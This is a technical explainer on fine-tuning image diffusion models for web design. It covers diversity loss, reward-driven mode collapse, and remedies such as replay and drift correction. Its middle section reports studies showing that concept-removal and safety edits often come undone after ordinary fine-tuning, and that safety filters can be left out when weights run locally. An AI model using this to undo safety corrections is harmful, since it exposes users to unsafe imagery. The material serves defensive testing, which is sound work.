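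Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100 and a base model draws four boats at 30, 40, 50 and 60. Training could move them to 50, 60, 70 and 80, which makes the boats paler on average but leaves them as varied as before. It could also move them to 44, 45, 45 and 46, which keeps the average at 45 but removes almost all the variety. Laria and colleagues found that colours drifted after customisation, and the drift could include both kinds of change because their index compares whole distributions of colours.

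Users can work around a new default style more easily than a loss of diversity. Someone who finds the boat images too pale can add "dark, stormy sky" to the prompt. But if ten seeds all produce the same composition, someone who wants ten different ones to choose from has to think up and describe each one.

### The diversity of four pictures

Friedman and Dieng proposed a measure of diversity in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing a method that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. A program compares every pair among n pictures and puts the similarities in a table, K, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. It then calculates the eigenvalues of K/n. These are n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

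Vendi Score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where any eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The result is roughly the number of different pictures in the set. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, it ranges from 1, if all the pictures are identical, to n, if they have nothing in common.

If every pair among four pictures of a boat has the same similarity, s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4. When s is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the score is 2.93. If post-training raises s to 0.9, they become 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score falls to 1.42. The variety among the four pictures has then dropped from the equivalent of about three completely different pictures to about one and a half.

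A simpler measure is the average distance between pairs of pictures. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* uses two versions, one based on LPIPS and one on DreamSim, another network for comparing pictures. But an average can hide duplicates. If distance is 1 − s, three identical boats and a fourth that is completely different have an average distance of 0.5. So do four boats where every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The Vendi Score distinguishes the two sets, giving 1.75 for the first and 2.93 for the second.

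Neither measure depends on whether the pictures show boats. A set of four pictures showing a boat, a laptop, a browser window and a grey smear would score close to 4, so a tester also needs to score how well the pictures fit the prompt. Both measures can also miss a change in the default look. If every boat becomes paler by the same amount, the boats may still be as similar to one another as before.

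### Why training favours one look

Filtering training pictures with a beauty score can skew the selection towards female portraits, soft focus and high brightness, according to the blog post *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025). People's tastes vary, so a single score leaves out much of what they like.

Training on AI-generated pictures can also make a model's images less varied in style. *Z-Image* avoided training on other models' output, warning that this can make the data more uniform. A firm that trains its model on thousands of example web pages generated by a stronger model runs the same risk, because its model may learn the layout the stronger model uses most.

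But supervised training doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that language models can start out too repetitive or too varied, and that fine-tuning can bring their diversity closer to that of the training examples in both cases. If image models behave similarly, training on web pages with many different layouts should harm diversity much less than training on pages built from a single template.

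Human preferences cause a different problem, because a reward model usually combines many people's votes into one score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a glossy picture of a boat and 40 percent prefer a matt one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn votes into rewards, the glossy picture's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An image model that only maximises the average reward will then draw only glossy boats.

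Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that this tendency is built into reward training. A Dirac delta is a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome.

Many developers counter this with a penalty for leaving the base model. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model only has to choose between two looks, the best share for each look is proportional to its share in the base model times e^(R/β), where R is its reward. Suppose the base model draws glossy and matt boats equally often. With β = 1, the best mix is 60 percent glossy, the same as the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it is 98 percent. A weak penalty can therefore turn a small majority preference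 into an almost uniform style.

### Krea 2 and Z-Image

Krea designed its open-weights model Krea 2 to produce a wide range of styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many image models have converged on a narrow set of default looks. They blame this partly on software that filters pictures for quality, which may reject a photograph that was blurred on purpose. They used quality scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to show the model high-scoring ones more often. They also kept AI-generated pictures out of pretraining, because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output.

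During pretraining, an early version of the model tended to draw flat-colour backgrounds and unwanted borders. The team removed the pictures responsible, which it identified partly by their range of colours and their share of black or white pixels. Web pages often have flat backgrounds and borders, so a firm that filtered its screenshots this way would lose much of its training set.

After pretraining, Lee and colleagues narrowed the range of training images in stages. For a middle stage, they chose sources that covered many styles well. They then fine-tuned separate versions of the model on small, hand-picked sets, each for a different visual domain, and combined the versions' weights into one general model. The Z-Image Team also merged several fine-tuned versions, each slightly better at something different, such as following instructions or producing attractive images.

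Preference training caused Krea a less obvious problem. The loss falls when the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse picture in a pair widens, even if the model becomes less likely to draw either. For example, if both pictures start with a log-probability of −10 and training lowers the better one to −12 and the worse one to −15, the gap grows from 0 to 3. Lee and colleagues saw this happen with several sets of preferences. The model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, and its pictures developed fine-grained flaws. The team added an extra loss to reduce the drift.

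In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Lee compared four pictures from Krea 2 with four from an OpenAI model, all for the prompt "burning skull". Krea 2's pictures varied, while the OpenAI model's all showed an orange skull in a similar composition. The example illustrates low diversity well because each of the OpenAI model's pictures was acceptable on its own. But Lee was promoting Krea 2 and chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is in general.

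The Z-Image project's README rates Omni-Base, the checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning, "high" for diversity and "medium" for visual quality. The ratings are reversed for the later, supervised checkpoint. This fits the team's stated aim of narrowing the range of pictures to improve their quality.

These are the developers' own ratings, and neither the README nor the model card gives measurements to support them. The ratings also seem to depend on which models are being compared. The README rates the supervised checkpoint's diversity "medium" compared with Omni-Base, while the *Z-Image* model card rates the same checkpoint "high" compared with the distilled Turbo version. In January 2026 the README still listed Omni-Base as "to be released", so outsiders couldn't yet measure how its diversity differed from the supervised checkpoint's.

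If the ratings are right, a firm that wants varied web designs should consider starting from an earlier checkpoint. Krea, for example, publishes an undistilled version of its model, which it describes as "diverse and highly malleable", and advises developers to use that version for further training.

### Variety after several rounds of training

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* also measured diversity as Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned its five subjects in turn. Mode collapse means a model's pictures become nearly identical. The model trained on a small set of pictures of each subject for up to 800 steps, and all 860 million weights of its denoising network could change. The study repeated the sequence ten times with different seeds.

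It compared plain fine-tuning with several kinds of replay. One kind kept ten full-size pictures of earlier subjects, and another kept 480 latents in about the same space, 31 megabytes. A separate model was trained on all five subjects together, to show what is possible without training on them in sequence. The table gives the average diversity scores after training on the last subject.

| Training method | Dog (first) | Toy | Cat | Backpack | Soft toy (last) |
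|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Replay, 10 pictures | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Replay, 480 latents | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| All subjects together | 1.68 | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

Replaying latents kept the dog pictures about as varied as training on everything together did. Replay's advantage over plain fine-tuning was statistically significant for the dog and the toy, but not for the other three subjects.

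By the time the plain fine-tuned model was scored, its dog prompts mostly produced later subjects, so its low scores don't show that it drew the same dog repeatedly. The dog's score of 1.13 is close to the soft toy's 1.15, which would make sense if both prompts produced much the same pictures. The model had lost the subject as well as the variety, and the score can't be used to separate the two losses.

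Forgetting also can't explain all of the sameness. The backpack scored only 1.14 even when the model learned all five subjects together, perhaps because the training pictures of it were too few or too similar.

Much of latent replay's success probably comes from the number of examples, since the same memory holds 48 times as many latents as full-size pictures. Replaying 100 full-size pictures raised the dog's score to 1.34. The choice of examples also mattered. When the program replayed the stored latents that most resembled the new subject, the dog scored only 1.10, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

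The scores can be used to compare methods within the study, but not to compare its results with other work. Each score is based on only ten pictures per subject, and the formula the study gives for its Vendi Score uses how crowded each picture's neighbourhood is instead of the usual eigenvalues. The comparison also leaves out the model's diversity before this training.

### A reward for correct spelling

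A web design firm might want to reward its model for spelling words correctly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tested such a reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer trained with flow matching. They used 20,000 prompts that each asked for a sign with a particular text on it. After the model drew a sign, software read the text and calculated

r = max(1 − Nₑ/N, 0)

where N is the number of characters in the requested text and Nₑ is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the spelling. If the prompt asks for "Book a table" and the sign reads "Bok a tabel", Nₑ is 3 and N is 12, so the reward is 0.75.

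The model drew 24 pictures for each prompt. The program subtracted the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the pictures score 1 and half score 0.5, they get +1 and −1. These numbers set how strongly training moves the model towards or away from each picture. A flow-matching model is normally random only in its starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness at every step to let the model explore.

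This reward ignores everything except the text. A sign with ugly textures or strange colours gets full marks if the spelling is right. To keep the rest of the picture close to what the base model would draw, Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is

k(t) × ‖u_trained − u_base‖²

where u_trained and u_base are the two models' estimates for the same unfinished picture, and k(t) depends on the noise level.

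Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment with two other rewards. One was for passing GenEval's tests of object combinations, and the other came from PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. They checked for side effects by scoring pictures made from DrawBench, a varied set of general prompts. In the table, DeQA measures technical flaws such as distortion, and ImageReward estimates human preference. Higher scores are better throughout.

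| Reward | Penalty | Score on the rewarded task, before and after | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Spelling | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
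| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, training on the spelling reward made pictures for general prompts worse on all three quality measures. With the penalty, the model spelled almost as well and kept nearly all of its quality. This is good news for design firms, though the model could still have lost particular concepts without much change in the averages. Signs are also much easier to render than web pages, which can have several paragraphs of small text.

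PickScore had a different side effect. Without the penalty, all three quality scores were higher than the base model's, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. A developer who looked only at the quality scores would have missed this. With the penalty, different seeds still gave varied pictures, but the aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.92, so the default look had probably still changed.

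The penalty's main drawback was that the model took more training steps to reach the same reward. Stopping the unpenalised training early didn't give the same combination of high reward and good quality. Developers also have to choose β. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for spelling and GenEval but 0.01 for PickScore. Even with the penalty, they occasionally saw reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Later work on collapse

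The evidence for the PickScore collapse consists of example pictures. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the Flow-GRPO experiments did not measure diversity. They also object that developers have to find β by trial and error and that the penalty makes training much slower.

Chen and colleagues trace the collapse to biases in the reward models. In one example, an image model given a prompt for a minimalist image produced an oily, overworked picture, but HPS-v2.1, a widely used reward model, still scored it highly. The score fell when they added the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring. Their method learns this kind of correction automatically by adjusting the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt, then trains the image model on the corrected reward.

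They also built DivGenBench, a test with 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety: people, styles, layouts and tones. It measures whether a model can still produce different looks when the prompt asks for them. The Vendi Score for one prompt measures how much the images from different seeds vary. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might produce both watercolours and photographs on request, but draw the same watercolour with every seed.

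DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, rewards diversity during training. In tests, it produced 3.9 to 81.4 percent more diversity than other methods that did equally well on the task. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the comparison method.

Krea had to add a similar reward to its prompt expander, a language model that turns short requests into detailed prompts. The company trained the expander partly on the quality of the resulting pictures and found that it could settle on one safe style, so it also rewarded differences between pictures for the same request. Variety fell quickly when Krea tried to phase this reward out, so the company kept it throughout training. A web design model used with a prompt expander could therefore produce repetitive pages even if the image model itself is still diverse.

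Some low diversity can be reversed without more training. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) changes how a model generates images without changing its weights. It increased the diversity of FLUX, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, and the images from Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5 fit the prompt about as well as before. These models must therefore have been capable of more varied images than they normally produced. It is less clear how much variety the method could recover after a collapse as severe as the one with PickScore.

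### When a house style is the goal

A firm may be training a model because it wants a strong house style. A bank, for example, wants all its web pages to look as if they belong to the same bank, so a fall in their diversity could be a sign that training succeeded. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* describes post-training in general as deliberate mode collapse, in which the developer steers a broad model towards a chosen aesthetic.

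This is a good argument against treating every loss of diversity as damage, but a house style usually fixes only some features, such as colours, lettering and spacing. The layout and photographs should still vary, especially if designers use the model to compare several drafts of a page. A single diversity score for the whole picture doesn't show whether the pages have become alike in their colours, as intended, or in their layouts.

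Wanting a house style for web pages gives the firm no reason to want less variety in pictures of fishing boats. A uniform style of boat may not matter if the model will draw only web pages, but if it also has to supply photographs and illustrations for those pages, the firm's customers could all get boats that look the same.

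## Do safety and bias corrections survive later fine-tuning?

Some developers change a model's weights to correct a particular behaviour, such as to stop it drawing nudity or a certain celebrity, or to make it draw women as well as men for the prompt "CEO". Researchers call this a model edit, and concept removal is one kind. Most removal methods were built for older models, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026) offers one for flow-matching models such as Z-Image.

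A safety or bias correction depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, so later training can undo it, just as it can make the model forget how to draw unrelated subjects such as herons. A firm could easily miss the loss, because the model's web page designs may look excellent and few designers would think to test it with unsafe prompts.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

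The earlier model with two weights can illustrate this. Its base weights are (1, 1). Suppose the input (0.6, 0.8), which gives an output of 1.4, now represents a concept the developer wants to remove. The smallest weight change that brings this output to 0 gives the weights (0.16, −0.12). It also reduces the web page output, for the input (1, 0), from 1 to 0.16. A firm then trains the model on web pages until that output is 2, which changes the weights to (2, −0.12). The output for the removed concept rises to 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.12 = 1.10, most of its original value, although the firm's training data never included the concept.

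A more careful edit, with weights (1, −0.75), would have left the web page output at 1 and still given 0 for the removed concept. After the same web page training, the concept's output would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Nearly half of the concept's return in the first case therefore came from repairing the damage that the edit had done to the web page output, and the rest came from the overlap between the two inputs.

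Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, analysed a larger linear model and concluded that any overlap between the new training and the removed concept brings some of the concept back. Their formula proves less than this. It says that the part of the training update that points towards the removed concept is at least

2 √(1 − α) √γ

where 1 − α is the share of noise and γ is the smallest overlap between any direction in the new training and the removed concept. If even one direction has no overlap, γ is 0 and the formula guarantees nothing. Thousands of varied pictures would almost certainly include such a direction, so only experiments can show how well an edit survives.

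### Edits to three models

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* tested two editing methods. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new attention weights directly from a formula. The study used it to balance the genders shown for six professions and to remove unsafe content. ReFACT changes the text encoder to give a phrase a new meaning, such as making "lime" produce a lemon.

The study tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, but not in every combination. For example, it left out UCE with SDXL because that pair produced noisy pictures. It fine-tuned the models on 1,220 anime-style pictures or a few photographs of single subjects, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth and DoRA, a variant of LoRA with more freedom to change the weights.

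The study concludes that edits generally fail to persist and that DoRA reverses them most strongly, but its figures only partly support these conclusions. For unsafe content, people rated pictures generated from 50 prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with a filter that replaces pictures it classifies as unsafe with black ones, which the raters couldn't judge. The table gives the number of pictures out of 50.

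| Model and fine-tuning | Unsafe, no edit | Unsafe, edited | Blocked, no edit | Blocked, edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, none | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, full | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA | 14 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DoRA | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, none | 11 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fine-tuned | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

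After full fine-tuning, the number of unsafe pictures from the edited model rose from 2 to 8, but the number blocked by the filter fell from 7 to 0. If blocked pictures also count as unsafe, the total went from 9 to 8, so the edit survived. The total fell from 9 to 5 with DoRA and rose from 9 to 15 with LoRA, the only method that clearly weakened the edit. FLUX had no blocked pictures, and its increase from 3 to 7 unsafe pictures suggests a partial loss, though a difference of four is too small to be sure.

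The gender edit also survived better than the study suggests. The average bias score over the six professions fell from 0.77 to 0.55 with the edit, and was between 0.49 and 0.61 after fine-tuning. The study counts a change in either direction as a loss. Its largest "loss", for teachers after LoRA training, was a move from 0.53 to 0.24, which is closer to 0, the value it defines as perfect balance. The study also calls the score a gender ratio, which would make 0.5 the balance point. If so, the average distance from balance was 0.29 before the edit, 0.05 after it and 0.10 to 0.14 after fine-tuning, so most of the correction survived.

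ReFACT's edits held up well in Stable Diffusion 1.4, still working in 82 to 84 percent of cases after LoRA training and 75 to 82 percent after DoRA. In SDXL they worked in only 17 to 49 percent of cases after fine-tuning, but they had also worked less well there before it. The study recommends UCE as the more durable method, but it used UCE and ReFACT for different tasks, so the comparison isn't fair.

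### Removed concepts that return

Suriyakumar and colleagues found much larger losses. They tested seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then trained the models on similar kinds of pictures. For example, after removing a hundred celebrities, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows the percentage of the time that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the removed content before and after this training, for four of the methods.

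| Removal method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

UCE was the most stable, but it had removed little unsafe content in the first place. Its success with names and objects fits the two-weight example, since its formula includes terms that protect other concepts. Models treated with four of the seven methods, including UCE, also sometimes drew a removed concept when prompted for something else. For example, one drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

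Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found that suppressed concepts can return after training on harmless cartoon pictures, so the new pictures don't have to resemble the suppressed concept. The concepts often return early, before the model has fully learned the new style. The effect was stronger when the new pictures did resemble the suppressed concept, so training on web pages might do less to bring back a removed celebrity than training on pictures of other celebrities.

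Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on pictures without artists' signatures raised the share of its generated pictures with signatures from 3 to 25 percent. They interpret this as a hidden ability coming back. This result is weaker evidence about safety edits, because the developer hasn't disclosed whether it ever suppressed signatures.

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem that scores a model's safety, picture quality, fit to the prompt and robustness to harmless fine-tuning. They saw similar failures in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so the problem isn't limited to the oldest models.

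They also found LoRA safer than full fine-tuning for most of the more robust removal methods, although LoRA did worst in the table of unsafe pictures above. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the correction matters. When they made the correction by changing all the weights, LoRA training left the share of unsafe pictures almost unchanged, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.2. But when the correction was itself a LoRA, the share rose from 3.9 to 20.0 percent. A firm therefore can't assume that LoRA will preserve a correction.

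### Defences

Kim and colleagues propose keeping the safety correction in a separate LoRA. The developer takes it off while training on the new domain and puts it back afterwards. If S is the safety correction and D is the change learned from web pages, the final weights are

W′ = W + S + D

Because the fine-tuning adapter D is trained without the safety correction S, the training cannot counteract S. On prompts for harmful content, a classifier flagged 41.4 percent of pictures before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on three cartoon datasets, the average was 66.6 percent with ordinary LoRA training and 48.7 percent with the separate correction. With the separate correction, the model learned new subjects about as well as with ordinary training.

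This only works if the firm has the correction as a separate file. If the developer has merged it into the published weights, the firm can't remove it. Even as separate files, S and D change the same weights, so they can interfere when combined.

Other defences try to make the edited model itself harder to change. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposed pushing the model's internal representations of clean and harmful pictures further apart, so that forgetting hinders later training on harmful ones. The paper reported that this method preserved the model's ability to draw clean pictures and prevented it from drawing harmful ones after malicious training.

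However, in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) later found that the method improved only slightly on existing ones and noticeably reduced the model's general usefulness. They also found that many leading removal methods fail after harmless fine-tuning, which is the more relevant case for a design firm.

Their own method, ResAlign, repeatedly simulates later fine-tuning while it removes the unwanted content. It minimises

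H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

where θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. H is low when the model is bad at drawing harmful pictures, and R measures how far its other estimates have moved from the original model's. The last term penalises any harmful ability that comes back during the simulation. Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer than earlier methods did across many datasets and kinds of fine-tuning. The protection probably depends on how closely the simulations resemble the real training, and screenshots full of small text may be unlike anything in them.

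*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) takes a harsher approach, making a model lose related harmless concepts if it relearns a removed one. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that this method can't distinguish malicious from legitimate training. If they are right, a design firm could accidentally destroy harmless concepts while fine-tuning. They instead add a short round of training after the removal, changing the weights only in directions that hardly affect similar-looking concepts.

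Aladawi and colleagues tested their own defence and Meta-Unlearning on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using one painting style and one object, a golf ball. Without a defence, later training brought the style back, and at the peak it was recognisable in 71.4 percent of pictures. The peak was 28.6 percent with their method and 35.2 percent with Meta-Unlearning. Because their cutoff is 30 percent, they call their own result complete protection and Meta-Unlearning's a failure. Meta-Unlearning did better on the golf ball, with a peak of 22.5 percent compared with 40.0 percent for their method. Both defences helped, but neither kept the rate at the roughly 5 percent measured before the later training.

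### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts or finished pictures and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Fine-tuning the image model doesn't change the filter, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave it out. A firm that publishes its weights therefore can't control whether the filter runs, as it could if it offered the model only through a website.

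Fine-tuning can still make a filter less effective by changing the pictures it checks. Web pages are particularly difficult because the photographs in them are small. If a filter shrinks every picture to a width of 224 pixels before checking it, a photograph 300 pixels wide on a 1,440-pixel-wide page becomes only about 47 pixels wide, and the filter may not recognise what it shows. Checking each photograph separately would avoid this.

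### What a web design developer should retest

No study appears to have tested whether safety or bias corrections survive training on web pages, posters or other design work. The existing experiments used cartoons, celebrities, everyday objects and similar pictures, so a firm would have to test its own model to find out.

A safety test should give the starting checkpoint and the trained model the same unsafe prompts and the same ordinary prompts, since removed content can appear without being requested. The ordinary prompts should include requests for plain pictures and for web pages that show people, such as a page for a swimming school. The test should run first without the safety filter, to show what the weights can produce, and then with it.

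If a model produces no unsafe pictures in a test of 50, its true rate could still be about 6 percent. It takes about 300 pictures without a failure to make a rate above 1 percent unlikely. Automatic detectors also make mistakes. The one Alam and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 10 percent of the pictures that human raters judged safe and missed 11 percent of those they judged unsafe. If 2 percent of a model's pictures are unsafe, such a detector will flag almost 12 percent of all its pictures, most of them harmless, so people need to check the results.

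Bias needs its own test, because fine-tuning on web pages can introduce a bias as well as undo an earlier correction. If most of the screenshots show male executives and female receptionists, the model learns that pattern too. A firm should count who appears in images generated from both "a portrait of a lawyer" and "team page for a law firm".

Design models also risk putting offensive words in otherwise harmless pictures. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this, ToxicBench. Training that improves spelling could make such words more legible, even if the model is no more likely to produce them.

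If the design training has weakened a correction, the firm can reapply it afterwards, as *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* recommends. The firm then has to repeat its general tests, because safety training can damage harmless concepts in ways that FID and CLIP score miss, according to *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

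## Which changes to the training limit the damage?

Ordinary fine-tuning damages other abilities because its loss covers only web pages. Many remedies add a second term to that loss:

L(θ) = L_web(θ) + λR(θ)

L_web(θ) is the ordinary loss on web pages. R(θ) measures how much the model has lost or changed, and λ sets how heavily R(θ) counts. The model forgets if λ is too small and barely learns web design if λ is too large. A developer can also leave the loss as it is and restrict which weights may change, or train the model on images it generated itself.

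### Replay and prior preservation

In replay, the developer usually mixes earlier or general pictures into the training batches, and R is the ordinary loss on those pictures. If one picture in five is general, the total loss is proportional to L_web + 0.25 L_general, so λ is 0.25.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple model to show why replay matters. The model produces an old kind of output with probability β and a new kind with probability 1 − β. If it is trained only on new examples, the best value of β is 0, even though the model could keep both kinds perfectly. If a share ρ of the examples are old, the best value is ρ. Unlike this model, an image model also receives a prompt. The prompt "a fishing boat at dawn" is nothing like the caption of a web page, so a small share of general pictures may be enough to preserve the model's ability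 to draw boats.

Developers of open-weights models usually publish the weights without the pretraining pictures, so a firm has to find a substitute. DreamBooth, the method for teaching a model one subject from a few photographs, gets its extra pictures from the base model. Its prior-preservation loss is

L(θ) = E [‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² + λ‖ε′ − f(z′ₛ, s, c′; θ)‖²]

Here z is a photograph of the subject, with a caption c such as "a [V] dog", and z′ is a picture the base model generated from the plain caption c′, "a dog". The generated picture has its own random noise, ε′, and noise level, s.

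This loss protects only the class that the subject belongs to. If a web design firm applied the method literally, the class would be "web page" and the extra pictures would show ordinary web pages. These might stop the model from drawing every page in the firm's house style, but they would include few unrelated subjects, such as herons. It would be better to use pictures that the base model draws from a wide range of prompts. Some of these will contain the base model's mistakes, such as badly drawn hands, so the firm should remove the worst pictures before training.

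### Penalising changed outputs

Laria and colleagues changed one part of the DreamBooth loss in their 2024 study of open-world forgetting. They replaced the noise ε′ with the base model's estimate of it. Leaving out the weights for different noise levels, their loss is

L(θ) = E [‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖² + λ‖f(z′ₛ, s, c′; θ₀) − f(z′ₛ, s, c′; θ)‖²]

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights. They call the second term drift correction.

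The two targets have different effects because no network can recover random noise exactly. Suppose the noise in one cell of the grid was 1.3 and the base model estimates 1.0. Prior preservation pulls the estimate towards 1.3, so it keeps changing the model to fit the particular extra pictures. Drift correction pulls the estimate towards 1.0, so its error is zero at the start of training and it has an effect only once the model's estimates have moved.

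Laria and colleagues tested drift correction on the same ten subjects and seven sets of photographs they had used to measure forgetting. The table gives results for DreamBooth with LoRA. Average accuracy is the percentage of photographs that the models classified correctly, and the next two columns show how many points the worst class lost. A higher likeness score means the model's pictures of its new subject look more like the real subject.

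| Added to the loss | Average accuracy | Worst class, CIFAR-10 | Worst class, Pets | Likeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, no training | 62.1 | – | – | – |
| Prior preservation | 58.1 | 32.4 | 36.4 | 0.424 |
| Drift correction | 61.0 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 0.432 |
| Both | 61.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 0.428 |

Using both terms cut the average loss from 4.0 points to 0.9, and drift correction alone did nearly as well. The models drew their new subjects just as faithfully. With both terms, accuracy on food and on aircraft still fell by about 2 points each. The 24 participants in a user study preferred the drift-corrected pictures 66 percent of the time.

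The extra pictures all came from the subject's own class, so a model learning a particular lamp was given extra pictures only of ordinary lamps. It still kept more of its ability to recognise flowers and pets. Holding the estimates for lamps steady must have restricted the shared weights enough to protect other subjects too. Applying the penalty to a wide range of general pictures might protect the model's abilities further.

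For concepts closely related to the subject, drift correction almost eliminated the change in KID but left some change in colour. This is a drawback for web design, because training on it is likely to make the colours in unrelated pictures paler.

In experiments on language models, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty on changes to the model's outputs prevented forgetting better than the ordinary loss on the same replayed data. It also found that if pretraining has nearly used up a small model's capacity, the model may be unable to learn anything new without overwriting something old, whatever penalty is used.

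The penalty takes extra computation, because the base model also has to estimate the noise for each extra picture, but it needn't take much extra memory. *FullFlow* (2026), a method for teaching image models to generate text, trains LoRA layers and gets the base model's estimate by switching them off. It applies the penalty to its new training pictures, because the method is meant to leave how the model generates images unchanged. A web design firm should apply the penalty only to general pictures, because on screenshots it would discourage the changes the firm wants.

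### Penalising or blocking changes to the weights

The simplest weight penalty needs no old pictures at all:

R(θ) = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

An L2 penalty adds up the squared change in every weight. It treats all weights alike, although some matter much more to the old abilities than others.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, gives each weight its own importance:

R(θ) = Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which is high if a small change in that weight strongly affects how well the model fits the old data. Suppose training on web pages requires two weights to rise by a total of 1, split in any way. The L2 penalty is lowest if each rises by 0.5. If the first weight's Fisher information is 4 and the second's is 1, the EWC penalty is lowest when the first rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. EWC therefore shifts more of the change to the weight that the old abilities depend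 on less.

The developer needs old data, or a substitute for it, to calculate F. The usual version also treats each weight separately, so it can miss cases where two changes are harmless alone but damaging together.

Sparse updates block some changes completely. At each step, weight i changes by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηmᵢgᵢ

where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the update that the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) proposes, and mᵢ is 1 if the weight may change and 0 if it may not. Half fine-tuning (HFT) chooses a random half of the weights for each new task and freezes the rest. After two tasks, about a quarter of the weights still have their original values. MoFO ranks the weights after every step by their momentum, a running average of recent gradients, and updates only the top portion. Because the ranking changes during training, most weights may eventually move.

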